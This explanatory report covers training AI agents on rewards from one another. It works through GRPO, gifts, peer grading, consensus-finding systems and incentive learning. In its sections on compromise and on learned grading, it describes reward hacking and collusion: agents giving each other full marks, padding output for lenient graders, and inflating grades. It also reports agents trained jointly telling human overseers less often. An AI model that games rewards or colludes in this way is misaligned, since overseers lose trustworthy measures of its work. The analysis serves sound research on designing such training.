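# Training AI agents on rewards from one another: how compromise is reached and how it fails

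## What it means for one model to reward another

Multi-agent training means training several AI models together, where each model's actions affect the others. Developers use it to teach models to divide up a job, bargain, or check one another's work. Some of the reward in this training can be peer reward, meaning reward that one agent receives because of what another agent in the same system does, says or decides. For example, one model may transfer reward to another, grade its work, earn reward for agreeing with it, or need its consent before either earns anything. Peer reward is useful because nobody has to supply the right answer in advance, which matters most for questions that have no agreed answer. However, agents that can influence each other's reward can sometimes collect it without doing anything useful.

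### How reward changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey, describes an agent that observes a situation, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the agent learns from its rewards, aiming to maximize their expected total. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The policy is the model itself, because its weights determine the probability of every possible answer to every prompt. In the simplest case, the model receives one reward, when the answer is complete.

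Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights directly. The plainest of them, REINFORCE, has the model produce an answer, observes the reward, and then applies this update:

new weights = old weights + η × reward × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

Here π(answer | prompt) is the probability the model gave its answer, the gradient ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest, and η is a small step size. A positive reward makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The rule doesn't depend on why the reward was high, so an answer that scored well through a flaw in the scoring is reinforced as much as one that deserved its score.

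Raw rewards are a noisy training signal. If every reward is positive, training raises the probability of every sampled answer, even the poor ones, and the larger increases for better answers outweigh the rest only over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the typical reward. The update then depends on the answer's advantage, meaning how much better or worse than usual it did.

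Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, obtains the baseline cheaply. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it again for the reasoning model of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Earlier methods estimated the baseline with a second neural network about as large as the model in training. GRPO samples several attempts at the same question (64 in the earlier work, 16 in the later) and compares them with one another. For attempt i in a group of G attempts, the advantage is

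A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, the attempt's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then raises the probability of attempts that beat the group's average and lowers the probability of those that fall short, as *COPO* (2025), a later paper on such methods, spells out. Four attempts are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Rewards of the four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
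|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 7, 6, 6, 6 | 6.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 6.1, 6, 6, 6 | 6.025 | 0.043 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The top row might be a maths problem that one attempt solved and three did not. The other rows might be marks out of ten from another model. Adding six points to every mark changes nothing, because only differences within the group count. But a grader that favours one attempt by a tenth of a point, for whatever reason, changes the model as much as a correct answer would. Murphy reports a related criticism that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make training unstable, and a variant called Dr GRPO drops the division for that reason. Without the division, the third row's advantages shrink to a tenth of the second row's. In the bottom row, all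 attempts earn the same reward, so the advantage is zero and the training signal fades. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation for tasks that are far too easy or far too hard, and it also applies when a grader gives every attempt full marks.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move by capping the effect of any single update and penalizing drift from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. The reference is one kind of anchor, meaning anything outside the agents' influence that constrains the reward. A few known answers or a mechanical check can also serve as anchors. An anchor can itself move during training. DeepSeek-R1's developers replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so it changed along with the model being trained, but with a lag.

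### Where the reward comes from

The most reliable rewards come from the environment. For maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 had to put its final answer in a set format, and a rule-based check compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Murphy calls these verifiable rewards.

Many tasks have no such check, so developers use an external judge, a model that scores the agents' outputs but is not one of the agents in training. It may be a reward model, fitted to human choices between pairs of answers, or a general language model with instructions to judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reprints a widely used set of such instructions, which tell the judge to ignore the order of the two answers, their length and the names of the assistants, all of which can sway such judges. DeepSeek's developers did not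 trust learned judges on reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. For general requests, where they had little choice, they used the judge's rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

Reward from another agent differs from an external judge's score mainly in that the agent giving it also earns reward. The scores or payments it gives are actions, and training will reinforce those that increase its own reward. The evaluator may also change during training. A frozen evaluator keeps its weights fixed, so its weaknesses stay the same while the model it scores searches for them. A live evaluator's weights change along with that model's, so it can learn to close a loophole, but it can also learn to score more leniently.

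Peer reward differs from joint reward, in which a team receives one score and every member learns from it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used joint reward to train two small coding models. One wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main function that used it. The models exchanged no messages, and both received the same score for the combined program. On a standard set of Python problems, the pair's programs passed 42.5% of the tests before training and 61.6% after it. One larger model working alone passed 64.8%, so the training taught the pair to combine their work more than it made them strong programmers.

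The largest recent example is in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), where a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists, all running on the same weights, received one collective advantage for everything any of them wrote. The organisation scored 39.0% on a hard benchmark of mathematical proofs, against 23.8% for the same model alone, though across all tasks a single agent with an equal budget of text recovered about four fifths of the average gain. Under a joint reward, no member can gain at another's expense, but the credit-assignment problem of working out who deserves the reward remains, since an idle specialist is reinforced as much as the one who solved the problem. Joint reward may also serve people outside the team less well. The agents kept refusing harmful actions almost without exception, but over the course of training they reported to human overseers less often in two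 of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the lack of any reward for outside reporting explains the drop, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

Some designs fall between the two. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), an agent earns reward when a fact it shares helps its teammates find the right option, for instance by raising the probability each assigns to that option from a quarter to a half. Its reward therefore depends on its effect on other agents, as in peer reward. But the right option is set externally, and an agent that faithfully passes on a false report earns no positive reward.

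### Gifts, grades, agreement and consent

This report covers four kinds of peer reward. A gift, or incentive, is an amount that one agent chooses to add to another's reward, as when a shopkeeper pays the café next door to put its bins out after closing time. A grade is a score that one model assigns to another's output, as when students mark each other's essays and the marks count towards the final result. A reward for agreement goes to both agents when their answers match. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station both gain by walking to the same spot, and almost any spot will do. Finally, an agent may get no reward unless its partner consents, as in a house sale, where neither side gets anything until both have signed.

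These forms give the agents different kinds of leverage. If the designer deducts a gift from the giver's own reward, the giver has a reason not to give it for nothing. Giving a high grade usually doesn't reduce the grader's reward, so little keeps grades from rising except whatever limits the designer adds. A reward for agreement depends on whether the two answers match, whatever those answers are. Consent gives each agent a veto, and an agent that would lose little if the talks failed can use its veto to ask for more.

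### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Once each agent has its own reward, there is in general no single best behaviour for the group, and game theory supplies the vocabulary for where things may settle. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners in separate cells, and each can stay silent or accuse the other. In Murphy's version, with years in jail as negative rewards and the row player's reward first:

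| | Other stays silent | Other accuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Accuse** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

Accusing shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year if the other stays silent and by two years if the other accuses. Each prisoner therefore does better by accusing, whatever the other does, so both accuse and serve three years. If both had stayed silent, each would have served one. Mutual accusation is the only equilibrium, and mutual silence is unstable because either prisoner can gain by breaking it. A social dilemma is any situation of this type, in which each agent's own incentive leads the group to a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

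Policy-gradient training leads both prisoners to accuse each other. If the other prisoner stays silent half the time, staying silent earns −3 on average and accusing earns −1.5. Within a group of sampled attempts, the accusations therefore tend to score above the mean, and training makes them more common. As the other prisoner becomes less likely to stay silent, the gap widens towards two years. This happens even if neither learner aims to harm the other or has any information that the other exists. Avoiding this outcome requires changing the numbers in the table, and one way to do that is a payment from one prisoner to the other.

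The designer's division of the reward can create or remove such a trap. Liu and colleagues give a small game in which two agents each pick one of two actions. The pair earns 10 in total if both pick the first, 7 if they differ and 0 if both pick the second. If the 10 is split equally and the 7 is split 4 and 3, with the larger share going to the agent that picked the second action, then both picking the first action is an equilibrium. If only the split of the 7 changes, to 6 and 1, each agent does better by switching to the second action as long as its partner stays with the first, so the pair ends up with 7 in total. There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise, and there the pair averages 6.

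Other games have more than one equilibrium. Suppose a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Going to the opera together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the football together, and the theory doesn't determine which one they will choose. Learning agents also aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose behavior changes as they learn.

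### Compromise and its lookalikes

An equilibrium may be good or bad for the agents, and good or bad for everyone else, so the fact that two agents have stopped changing their positions does not show that the outcome is good. A compromise is a position that each agent accepts but would not have chosen alone. Suppose two models summarise news stories, one trained to favour brevity and the other completeness. If one would have written fifty words and the other five hundred, and they settle on two hundred, that is a compromise, and the length reflects both preferences.

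Degenerate agreement earns high reward but carries no information about quality, truth or either side's interests. If two models are rewarded whenever they pick the same summary as the better of a pair, both may learn to pick whichever comes first on the page. They would then agree every time without breaking a rule or misleading anyone, since the reward depended only on their choices matching.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. One agent can do it alone. If one model writes summaries and another grades them, and the grader tends to score long text higher, the writer will learn to pad. The grader gains nothing from this and just measures quality poorly. Reward hacking can also happen without a second model. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball may learn to tap it over and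 over without trying to win.

In collusion, two or more agents coordinate, openly or tacitly, to gain reward by defeating the purpose of a rule or check that applies to them. If two models both write and grade summaries, and each one's reward depends on the marks it receives, they may come to give each other full marks for any summary. They need not exchange messages, provided that generous marks tend to bring generous marks back. This is also reward hacking, since the marks rise while the summaries do not improve, but it needs a different remedy. A better grader would deal with the padded summaries, but not with a grader that gains reward from its own leniency.

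All of these can look alike in a training log, with reward rising and disagreement falling. The practical question is when a reward that agents control leads them to a position worth agreeing on. Six systems are relevant to this question: agents that pay one another to cooperate, models that learn from other models' grades, the Consensus Game, a scheme that rewards answers for helping to predict other models' answers, two models with opposed values that negotiate, and agents that approve each other's work without checking it. The mechanism is easiest to see in a smaller case, where two agents score each other's proposals.

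## Two agents who score each other's proposals: a worked example

In this example, the two summarising models from earlier propose summary lengths on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent A favours brevity, so its ideal is 0, and agent B favours completeness, so its ideal is 1. Each agent proposes a length x, and its partner scores the proposal. This model is an illustration, not a result about trained systems. Its conclusions depend on assumptions about how agents score proposals, and real training is noisier, but a reader can check every step by hand.

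### Honest grades

An agent values a point at 1 minus the squared distance from its own ideal. A therefore values x at 1 − x², and B values it at 1 − (1 − x)². Assume for now that each agent grades its partner's proposal by the same formula it uses for its own. Training maximises

reward = (1 − w) × own value + w × partner's grade

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the designer puts on the partner's grade. For A's proposal this comes to

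R(x) = (1 − w)(1 − x²) + w(1 − (1 − x)²)

The reward peaks where its slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)x + 2w(1 − x) = 0, so x = w

B's problem is the mirror image, and its best proposal is 1 − w. One formula covers both agents:

x = (1 − w) × own ideal + w × partner's ideal

| w | A proposes | B proposes | Reward of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
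| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At w = 0.25 the agents' proposals move closer but still differ. At w = 0.5 the agents compromise by proposing the same point. At w = 1 each agent earns reward only for pleasing the other, so each proposes the point the other prefers, and they end up as far apart as they began. The reward is lowest at w = 0.5, so a designer who watched only the reward would miss the one setting that produced agreement.

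Even a small w moves the agents, because the first steps lose them little of their own value. If A goes from 0 to 0.1, it loses 0.01 of its own value and gains 0.19 in B's grade. With each further step, A loses more of its own value and gains less from B's grade, until the two effects balance at x = w. Neither agent's best proposal depends on what the other proposes, so each can find its best proposal separately. Nothing in the training leads to w = 0.5, so the designer has to choose that value.

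### The shape of the grades

Now let agents score by plain distance instead of squared distance, so that A values x at 1 − x and B values it at x. A's reward becomes

R(x) = (1 − w)(1 − x) + wx = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

This reward is a straight line, so it is highest at one end. When w is below 0.5, the line slopes down and A stays at 0. When w is above 0.5, it slopes up and A moves all the way to B's position, while B moves all the way to A's. At exactly 0.5, every position earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.51 would therefore take the agents from not moving at all to swapping positions, and no value of w would reliably produce a position in the middle.

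Squared distance is one case of a general rule. If the loss grows as distance to the power p, with p above 1, A's best proposal satisfies

x / (1 − x) = (w / (1 − w))^(1/(p − 1))

With w = 0.25, A settles at 0.10 when p is 1.5, at 0.25 when p is 2 and at 0.41 when p is 4. How far an agent moves therefore depends on both the weight and how sharply the scores fall as a proposal gets worse. A designer who uses a language model as the grader rarely knows the latter in advance.

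Research on social dilemmas uses almost the same blend of rewards. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much reward players must exchange before cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do. In the two-player case, each player keeps a share s of its own reward and receives a share 1 − s of its partner's, which matches the line model with s = 1 − w. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. After the exchange, defecting is worth s to the player and cooperating is worth 3(1 − s). The two are equal at s = 3/4, so the dilemma disappears once the players exchange more than a quarter of their rewards. In two milder dilemmas, where defecting is better only against some of the partner's choices, the threshold is a third. The best choice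 switches abruptly from defecting to cooperating because each player has only two actions.

When players can choose from a range of actions, they may cooperate partially. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which players contribute to a common fund that pays back more on the first part of each contribution than on the rest. Suppose four players hold a dollar each, and the fund triples the first half-dollar from each player, doubles the second, and splits the total equally. Players who keep more than 75% of their own reward contribute nothing, those who keep between 50% and 75% contribute half a dollar, and those who keep less than 50% contribute everything. Some players contribute only part of their dollar because the return drops partway. Squared distance has the same effect at every point on the line.

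In one of the 2025 experiments, seven agents picked apples from patches that never regrow once someone takes the last apple. Willis and colleagues first trained the agents to be selfish, then lowered the share of reward that each one kept. The group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. In a second game, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, the total rose more evenly, from 3,646 at 33% to 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%. One agent came to do nothing but clean, earning only its share of the others' harvest. The thresholds are rough because each setting had five runs. They also depend on the starting point, since agents that had not first learned to be selfish cooperated while keeping a slightly higher share.

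### When agents learn how to grade

So far the agents' grades have followed a formula. Suppose instead that each agent chooses the grades it gives, and that both always give full marks. A's reward becomes (1 − w)(1 − x²) + w. The grade is now a constant, so A does best at 0 and B at 1, where they started. With w = 0.5, each agent earns 1 by staying there, the highest reward possible, compared with 0.75 under honest grading. If honest grading had already brought them both to 0.5, a switch to full marks would send them back to 0 and 1, and their rewards would rise as they moved apart.

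A has no incentive to grade B's proposal accurately, because A's grade enters B's reward and not A's own. A earns the same whether it gives 1, 0.4 or 0, so in a single round the training signal on A's grading is only noise. Honest grading is a Nash equilibrium, since A cannot gain by grading differently, but so is every other way of grading, for the same reason. If the grades start to drift, training doesn't correct them. The problem comes from training on the grades, and models can grade well before that. In a test with 12 agents, *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that peer scores tracked accuracy well on questions with known answers, although visible identities and the severity of individual judges affected the scores.

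Repeated rounds can make the grades drift upward. Suppose each extra point A gives in one round brings back ρ extra points from B in the next. This adds w × ρ to A's reward and takes nothing away, so whenever ρ is above zero, A gains by grading more generously, up to full marks. With w = 0.25 and ρ = 0.1, the gain is only 0.025 per point, but under group-relative training that can matter once the proposals have settled and little else varies. Returning favours also raises an agent's reward, because it gives the partner a reason to offer them.

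This kind of reciprocity is usually good. A classic strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's previous move and so rewards cooperation with cooperation. But a prisoner can always gain in the current round by accusing the other. If the prisoners know which round is the last, accusing is the better move in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A grader gains nothing from a harsh mark, even in the final round, so generous grading need not unravel in this way and is easier to sustain than cooperation between prisoners. Willis and colleagues also describe the folk theorem, a result that a game repeated without end has infinitely many equilibria. Honest grading can be one of them, but both agents get higher rewards when they give each other full marks.

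Deducting reward for each point an agent gives does not solve the problem. In the example above, a deduction of 0.03 per point would outweigh the 0.025 that generosity brings back, but agents would then do best by giving a grade of zero. The penalty has to fall on inaccurate grades, so the designer needs a way to identify them, such as including a few proposals whose quality is already known.

### A third agent and a shared outcome

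The incentives change when the group must adopt a single point. If we add agent C, whose ideal is 0 like A's, and choose x by combining the three honest grades, the result depends on how we combine them.

The sum of the grades is 2(1 − x²) + 1 − (1 − x)², which peaks where 4x = 2(1 − x), at x = 1/3. As x rises, A's and C's grades fall and B's rises, so the lowest grade is highest where they cross, at x = 1/2. The product is (1 − x²)²(1 − (1 − x)²), which peaks where 3x³ − 5x² − x + 1 = 0, at about x = 0.40.

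| Rule | Chosen point | Value to A and C, each | Value to B | Chosen point with plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The sum favors the larger group. If nine agents sat at 0 and only B at 1, the sum would pick 0.1, the product about 0.22, and the minimum still 0.5. Which of these is fair is a question of values. With plain distance, the sum ignores B, while the product still gives B something because any grade of zero makes the product zero.

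Giving full marks is now a poor strategy for an agent that has to live with the outcome, because the agent loses influence. If A and C give 1 to every point, their grades no longer distinguish one point from another, so B's grades alone decide and all three rules pick x = 1. An agent can gain influence by exaggerating its losses. If B reports three times its real loss at every point, the point picked by the sum rule moves from x = 1/3 to x = 0.6. The designer of a group system therefore has more reason to worry about overstated dislikes than about inflated marks.

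### Systems that predict what people will accept

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind applied these rules to real people's opinions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They asked small groups in the UK to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model turned each group's opinions into 16 candidate consensus statements. A second model, the reward model, predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's written opinion. A rule such as the mean, the product or the minimum combined the predictions into a score for each candidate, and the group saw the candidate with the highest score.

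The reward model learned from people's actual ratings. The statement writer learned from statements that people had rated as high-quality, so the predicted ratings influenced it only indirectly, through the choice of candidates for people to rate. When a question divided a group, 40.8% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers also left out some members' opinions without telling them, and those members rated their agreement with the result about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the statements reflected the particular opinions they were based on and were not just agreeable in general.

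The choice of rule made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already raised the agreement of the least satisfied member, so the rules tended to favour the same statements. Another possible reason, from the line model, is that the rules can differ only if the writer supplies candidates that are different enough. If the only candidates are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, for example, the sum, the product and the minimum all pick 0.4.

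The successor to this system is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and often moved towards a shared view afterwards. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the machine's statements at more than 56%. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine converts the predicted ratings into rankings and holds a simulated election with the Schulze method, a rule for ranked votes. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it. The machine uses rankings partly because numerical scores reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike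 an option. Rankings also prevent inflation, since moving one statement up moves another down.

Voting by rankings can ignore a minority. In the line model, A and C outvote B in any vote between two points, so the Schulze method picks whichever candidate is closest to 0. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the Habermas Machine in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The machine's tests showed that minority opinions influenced the statements on average, but its voting rule guarantees minorities nothing in any particular group. They propose giving each coalition a veto in proportion to its size. For example, a coalition of 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer 70% of the possible statements to it. In the line model, with possible points spread evenly from 0 to 1, B can block everything below 1/3, and A and C together can block everything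 above 1/3. That leaves only 1/3, the same point the sum picks. Because the veto uses only rankings, B cannot shift the result by exaggerating the strength of its dislike.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on simulated voters, measuring how far they had to relax the veto rule before each method's winner survived. On average across six topics, Schulze needed a relaxation of 0.3% to 1.1%, and choosing the statement with the most first places needed 1.3% to 8.7%. A method built for the veto rule needed at most 0.14%. Schulze's failures were small in these tests, so the objection is stronger as a point about what Schulze guarantees than about how it performed. Asking a language model to write the common ground directly was riskier. For a group of conservative voters on the topic of abortion, its statement needed a relaxation of 28% when the model knew nothing about the voters and 11% when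 it had descriptions of them.

A different approach applies the combining rule while the statement is being written. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, represent each participant by a language model and use the probability that this model assigns to a statement as the participant's value for it. Their search extends the statement piece by piece so as to raise the lowest value in the group, which is the minimum rule, and it did better for the worst-off participant than the Habermas Machine. Using probabilities also prevents a model from giving every statement full marks, because the probabilities must add up to one across all possible statements.

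None of these rules prevents vagueness. Every point on the line is a definite position, but a real statement can avoid taking one. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a public platform where AI agents represent people, write the candidate statements and rank them. It compares the platform's winning statements with those of nine other methods. Two AI judges rated the platform's statements the most representative of participants' views, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found that agents mostly rejected the specific statements as unrepresentative, while the other rated them almost as representative as the platform's, so the size of the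 trade-off is uncertain.

Low and colleagues expected problems from letting the same agents write statements and vote on them, since an agent might write to win instead of to represent its user. They found no sign of this, and the methods that separated the two tasks did worse. However, the platform's agents run on an existing model and do not learn from the votes, so the result is weak evidence about agents trained with rewards for winning.

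## Paying another agent to cooperate

A gift that one agent makes from its own reward is harder to inflate than a grade, and it can change what the recipient does. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one prisoner gives the other enough reward for staying silent, silence becomes the other's better choice. Learning to give is difficult because an agent has to discover that giving reward away now will bring it more later, once the recipient has changed its behaviour.

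### Gifts as ordinary actions

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took the simplest approach and added a "gift" action to each agent's list of moves. They tested it in Harvest, where ten agents pick apples from patches that can run out for good, as in Willis and colleagues' experiment. Each apple is worth 1, and apples grow back faster where others remain nearby. An agent can also fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. A gift is worth 1, which the agents within range share equally. Lupu and Precup compared three rules for who bears the cost:

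| Rule | Who bears the cost | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The giver, who loses 1 for each gift of 1 | None |
| Fixed budget | Nobody, since each gift adds new reward | 40 per episode |
| Replenishable budget | Nobody, since each gift adds new reward | 1 for every two apples the giver picks |

Without gifts, every agent's reward collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 because the agents stripped the apples. They recovered by learning to shoot one another, which left few enough agents on the map for the apples to keep growing. Rewards collapsed in the same way for agents with either kind of budget. Only the zero-sum agents avoided the collapse, and they reached their final performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

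The zero-sum agents did this mainly by shooting rivals, not by paying one another for restraint. Early in training, agents pick many of their actions at random, so they give gifts by accident, and each accidental gift loses a zero-sum agent a point if someone is in range. Lupu and Precup think that these agents learned to shoot early because it cleared away anyone who might receive such a gift. By the time the apples ran short, they were already good shots. For most of the collapse period they fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts, while removing more rivals. They also showed some sign of restraint. With both the beam and the gifts switched off, they became greedy more slowly than the other agents, but they still became greedy.

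By the end of training, gifts had almost disappeared under all three rules. An agent does best by keeping its own reward and accepting gifts from others, so giving lasts only if the giver gets something in return. Lupu and Precup's agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not stop giving to a particular agent that never gave back. Both kinds of gift are still used. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) makes giving a separate yes-or-no choice, so an agent can give without losing its turn.

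### Gifts and the starting point

Gifts can affect where learning leads even if they eventually disappear. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues studied this in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) using the Stag Hunt, where two players simultaneously choose to hunt or forage. Each player gets 2 if both hunt, 1 for foraging whatever the other does, and a loss for hunting alone. Hunting together and foraging together are both Nash equilibria. If the loss is 6 and the partner hunts with probability h, hunting earns 2h − 6(1 − h) on average, which exceeds 1 only when h is above 87.5%. Learners that start with a lower probability of hunting drift towards foraging. The set of starting points from which learning leads to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction.

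Wang and colleagues added zero-sum gifts of 10. They proved that in a one-shot game such gifts leave the equilibria in pure strategies unchanged, because an agent that drops its gift keeps the amount whatever the others do. Gifts can matter only along the way. In a calculation with exact gradients, they enlarged the basin for joint hunting, and larger gifts enlarged it more. The effect also appeared in most of the experiments with neural networks, which ran each version of the game 1,024 times from random starting points:

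| Payoff for hunting alone | Chance of partner hunting needed | Runs ending in joint hunting, no gifts | Runs ending in joint hunting, with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky but did slight harm when it was not, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. Most runs still ended in foraging. With four players, the share of runs that ended in joint hunting rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

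Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to gifts reducing the recipient's risk. Their formulas suggest another mechanism, at least for exact gradients. Since the players move at the same moment, a gift adds the same amount to the recipient's reward whether it hunted or foraged, so it does not change the recipient's preference. Gifts instead change learning through the reward the giver loses. Suppose both agents hunt without giving 40% of the time, forage without giving 10%, hunt and give 30%, and forage and give 20%. With a loss of 6 for hunting alone, hunting earns −0.4 on average and foraging earns 1, so without gifts training would favour foraging. With gifts of 10, an agent loses 10 on half of its choices, which lowers its average reward. Hunting without a gift then beats that average by 4.6, and foraging without a gift beats it by 6.0. But the size of the update also depends on how often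 the agent takes each action, so the push towards hunting (0.4 × 4.6 = 1.8) is three times the push towards foraging (0.1 × 6.0 = 0.6). The same effect strengthens foraging when foraging is the more common choice, but those starting points lead to foraging even without gifts.

In both studies, the accidental cost of giving seems to have mattered more than any payment for cooperation. Neither study produced agents that kept paying each other.

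### Why a "give reward" action learns poorly

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed a game called the Escape Room, in which one agent must take a loss for the other to gain. In the two-player version, an agent that goes to the door earns 10 if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for any other move, including pulling the lever, and gets 0 for staying put. The best joint result is 10 − 1 = 9. But the agent at the lever loses 1, so it does better to stay put, and then the door never opens.

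A payment of 2 for pulling the lever solves this. The agent at the lever earns −1 + 2 = 1, more than it would get by staying put, and the agent at the door keeps 10 − 2 = 8. Any payment above 1 makes pulling worthwhile, and one below 10 leaves the payer better off than if nobody had moved.

Suppose agent 1 can pay agent 2 as one of its ordinary actions, and decides whether to pay after seeing agent 2 pull the lever. Agent 1 earns 8 in the episode if it pays and 10 if it doesn't, so policy-gradient training makes paying less likely. Paying would lead agent 2 to pull again in later episodes, but the update credits an action only with rewards that follow it in the same episode. By the time agent 2 stops pulling, several updates have passed, and nothing in the training signal connects agent 1's loss to the missing payments.

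### Learning to Incentivize Others, step by step

In Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has a policy for choosing actions and a separate incentive function for rewarding other agents. The incentive function is a neural network with its own weights, written η. It takes in what the agent observes and what the other agents have just done, and outputs a reward for each of them between zero and a cap, which was 2 in the Escape Room. An agent cannot reward itself.

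In each round of training, the agents first play an episode and make their payments. The total reward of a recipient j is

total reward of j = reward of j from the environment + sum of payments to j from the other agents

The recipient then updates its policy weights θ by the usual policy-gradient rule:

θ̂_j = θ_j + β Σ_t ∇ log π_j(action_t | observation_t) × G_t

Here β is the step size and G_t is the recipient's total reward from step t onwards, including payments, with later rewards weighted slightly less. Because G_t includes the payments, the new weights θ̂_j depend on the giver's incentive weights η.

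The agents play a second episode with their updated policies, and the giver i observes how much it now earns from the environment, J_i. It adjusts η to raise

J_i(θ̂) − α × (payments made in the first episode)

where α sets how heavily the payments count against it. The gradient of the first term passes through the recipients' updates:

∇_η J_i = Σ_j (∇_η θ̂_j)ᵀ ∇_θ̂_j J_i

The factor ∇_η θ̂_j measures how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's update. It equals β Σ_t ∇ log π_j(action_t | observation_t) (∇_η G_t)ᵀ. The other factor measures how a slight change in the recipient's policy would affect the giver's earnings in the second episode. Their product estimates how changing the payment would affect the giver's earnings once the recipient has learned from it.

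The Escape Room shows the chain in numbers. To keep it simple, suppose that the game lasts one step, agent 1 always goes to the door, and agent 2 pulls the lever with a probability q that training adjusts directly. Agent 1 earns 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1 from the environment. If the payment for pulling is p, agent 2 earns q(p − 1), so one update moves it to

q̂ = q + β(p − 1)

When q and β are both 0.1, a payment of 2 raises agent 2's chance of pulling from q to q̂ = 0.2, and agent 1's expected earnings in the next episode rise from 0.1 to 1.2. With no payment, the chance falls to 0 and the expected earnings fall to −1. Each extra unit of payment raises q̂ by β, and agent 1's expected earnings rise by 11 per unit of q̂, so the gradient with respect to payment is 11β, or 1.1. An agent that treats paying as an ordinary action counts only the cost and misses this gain.

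### The price of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Yang and colleagues use a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always gains exactly 1. The table gives one player's reward, with its reward after a payment of 1.5 for cooperating in brackets:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 (0.5) | −3 (−1.5) |
| **Defect** | 0 (0) | −2 (−2) |

Without the payment, defecting is better in both columns. With it, cooperating is better in both columns by 0.5. In general, cooperation is the dominant choice, meaning the better one whatever the partner does, when

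payment for cooperating − payment for defecting > 1

The payer gains 2 when its partner cooperates, whichever move the payer makes. Any payment between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both better off than mutual defection. In the earlier example of the prisoners, accusing gains up to 2, so the payment would have to exceed 2.

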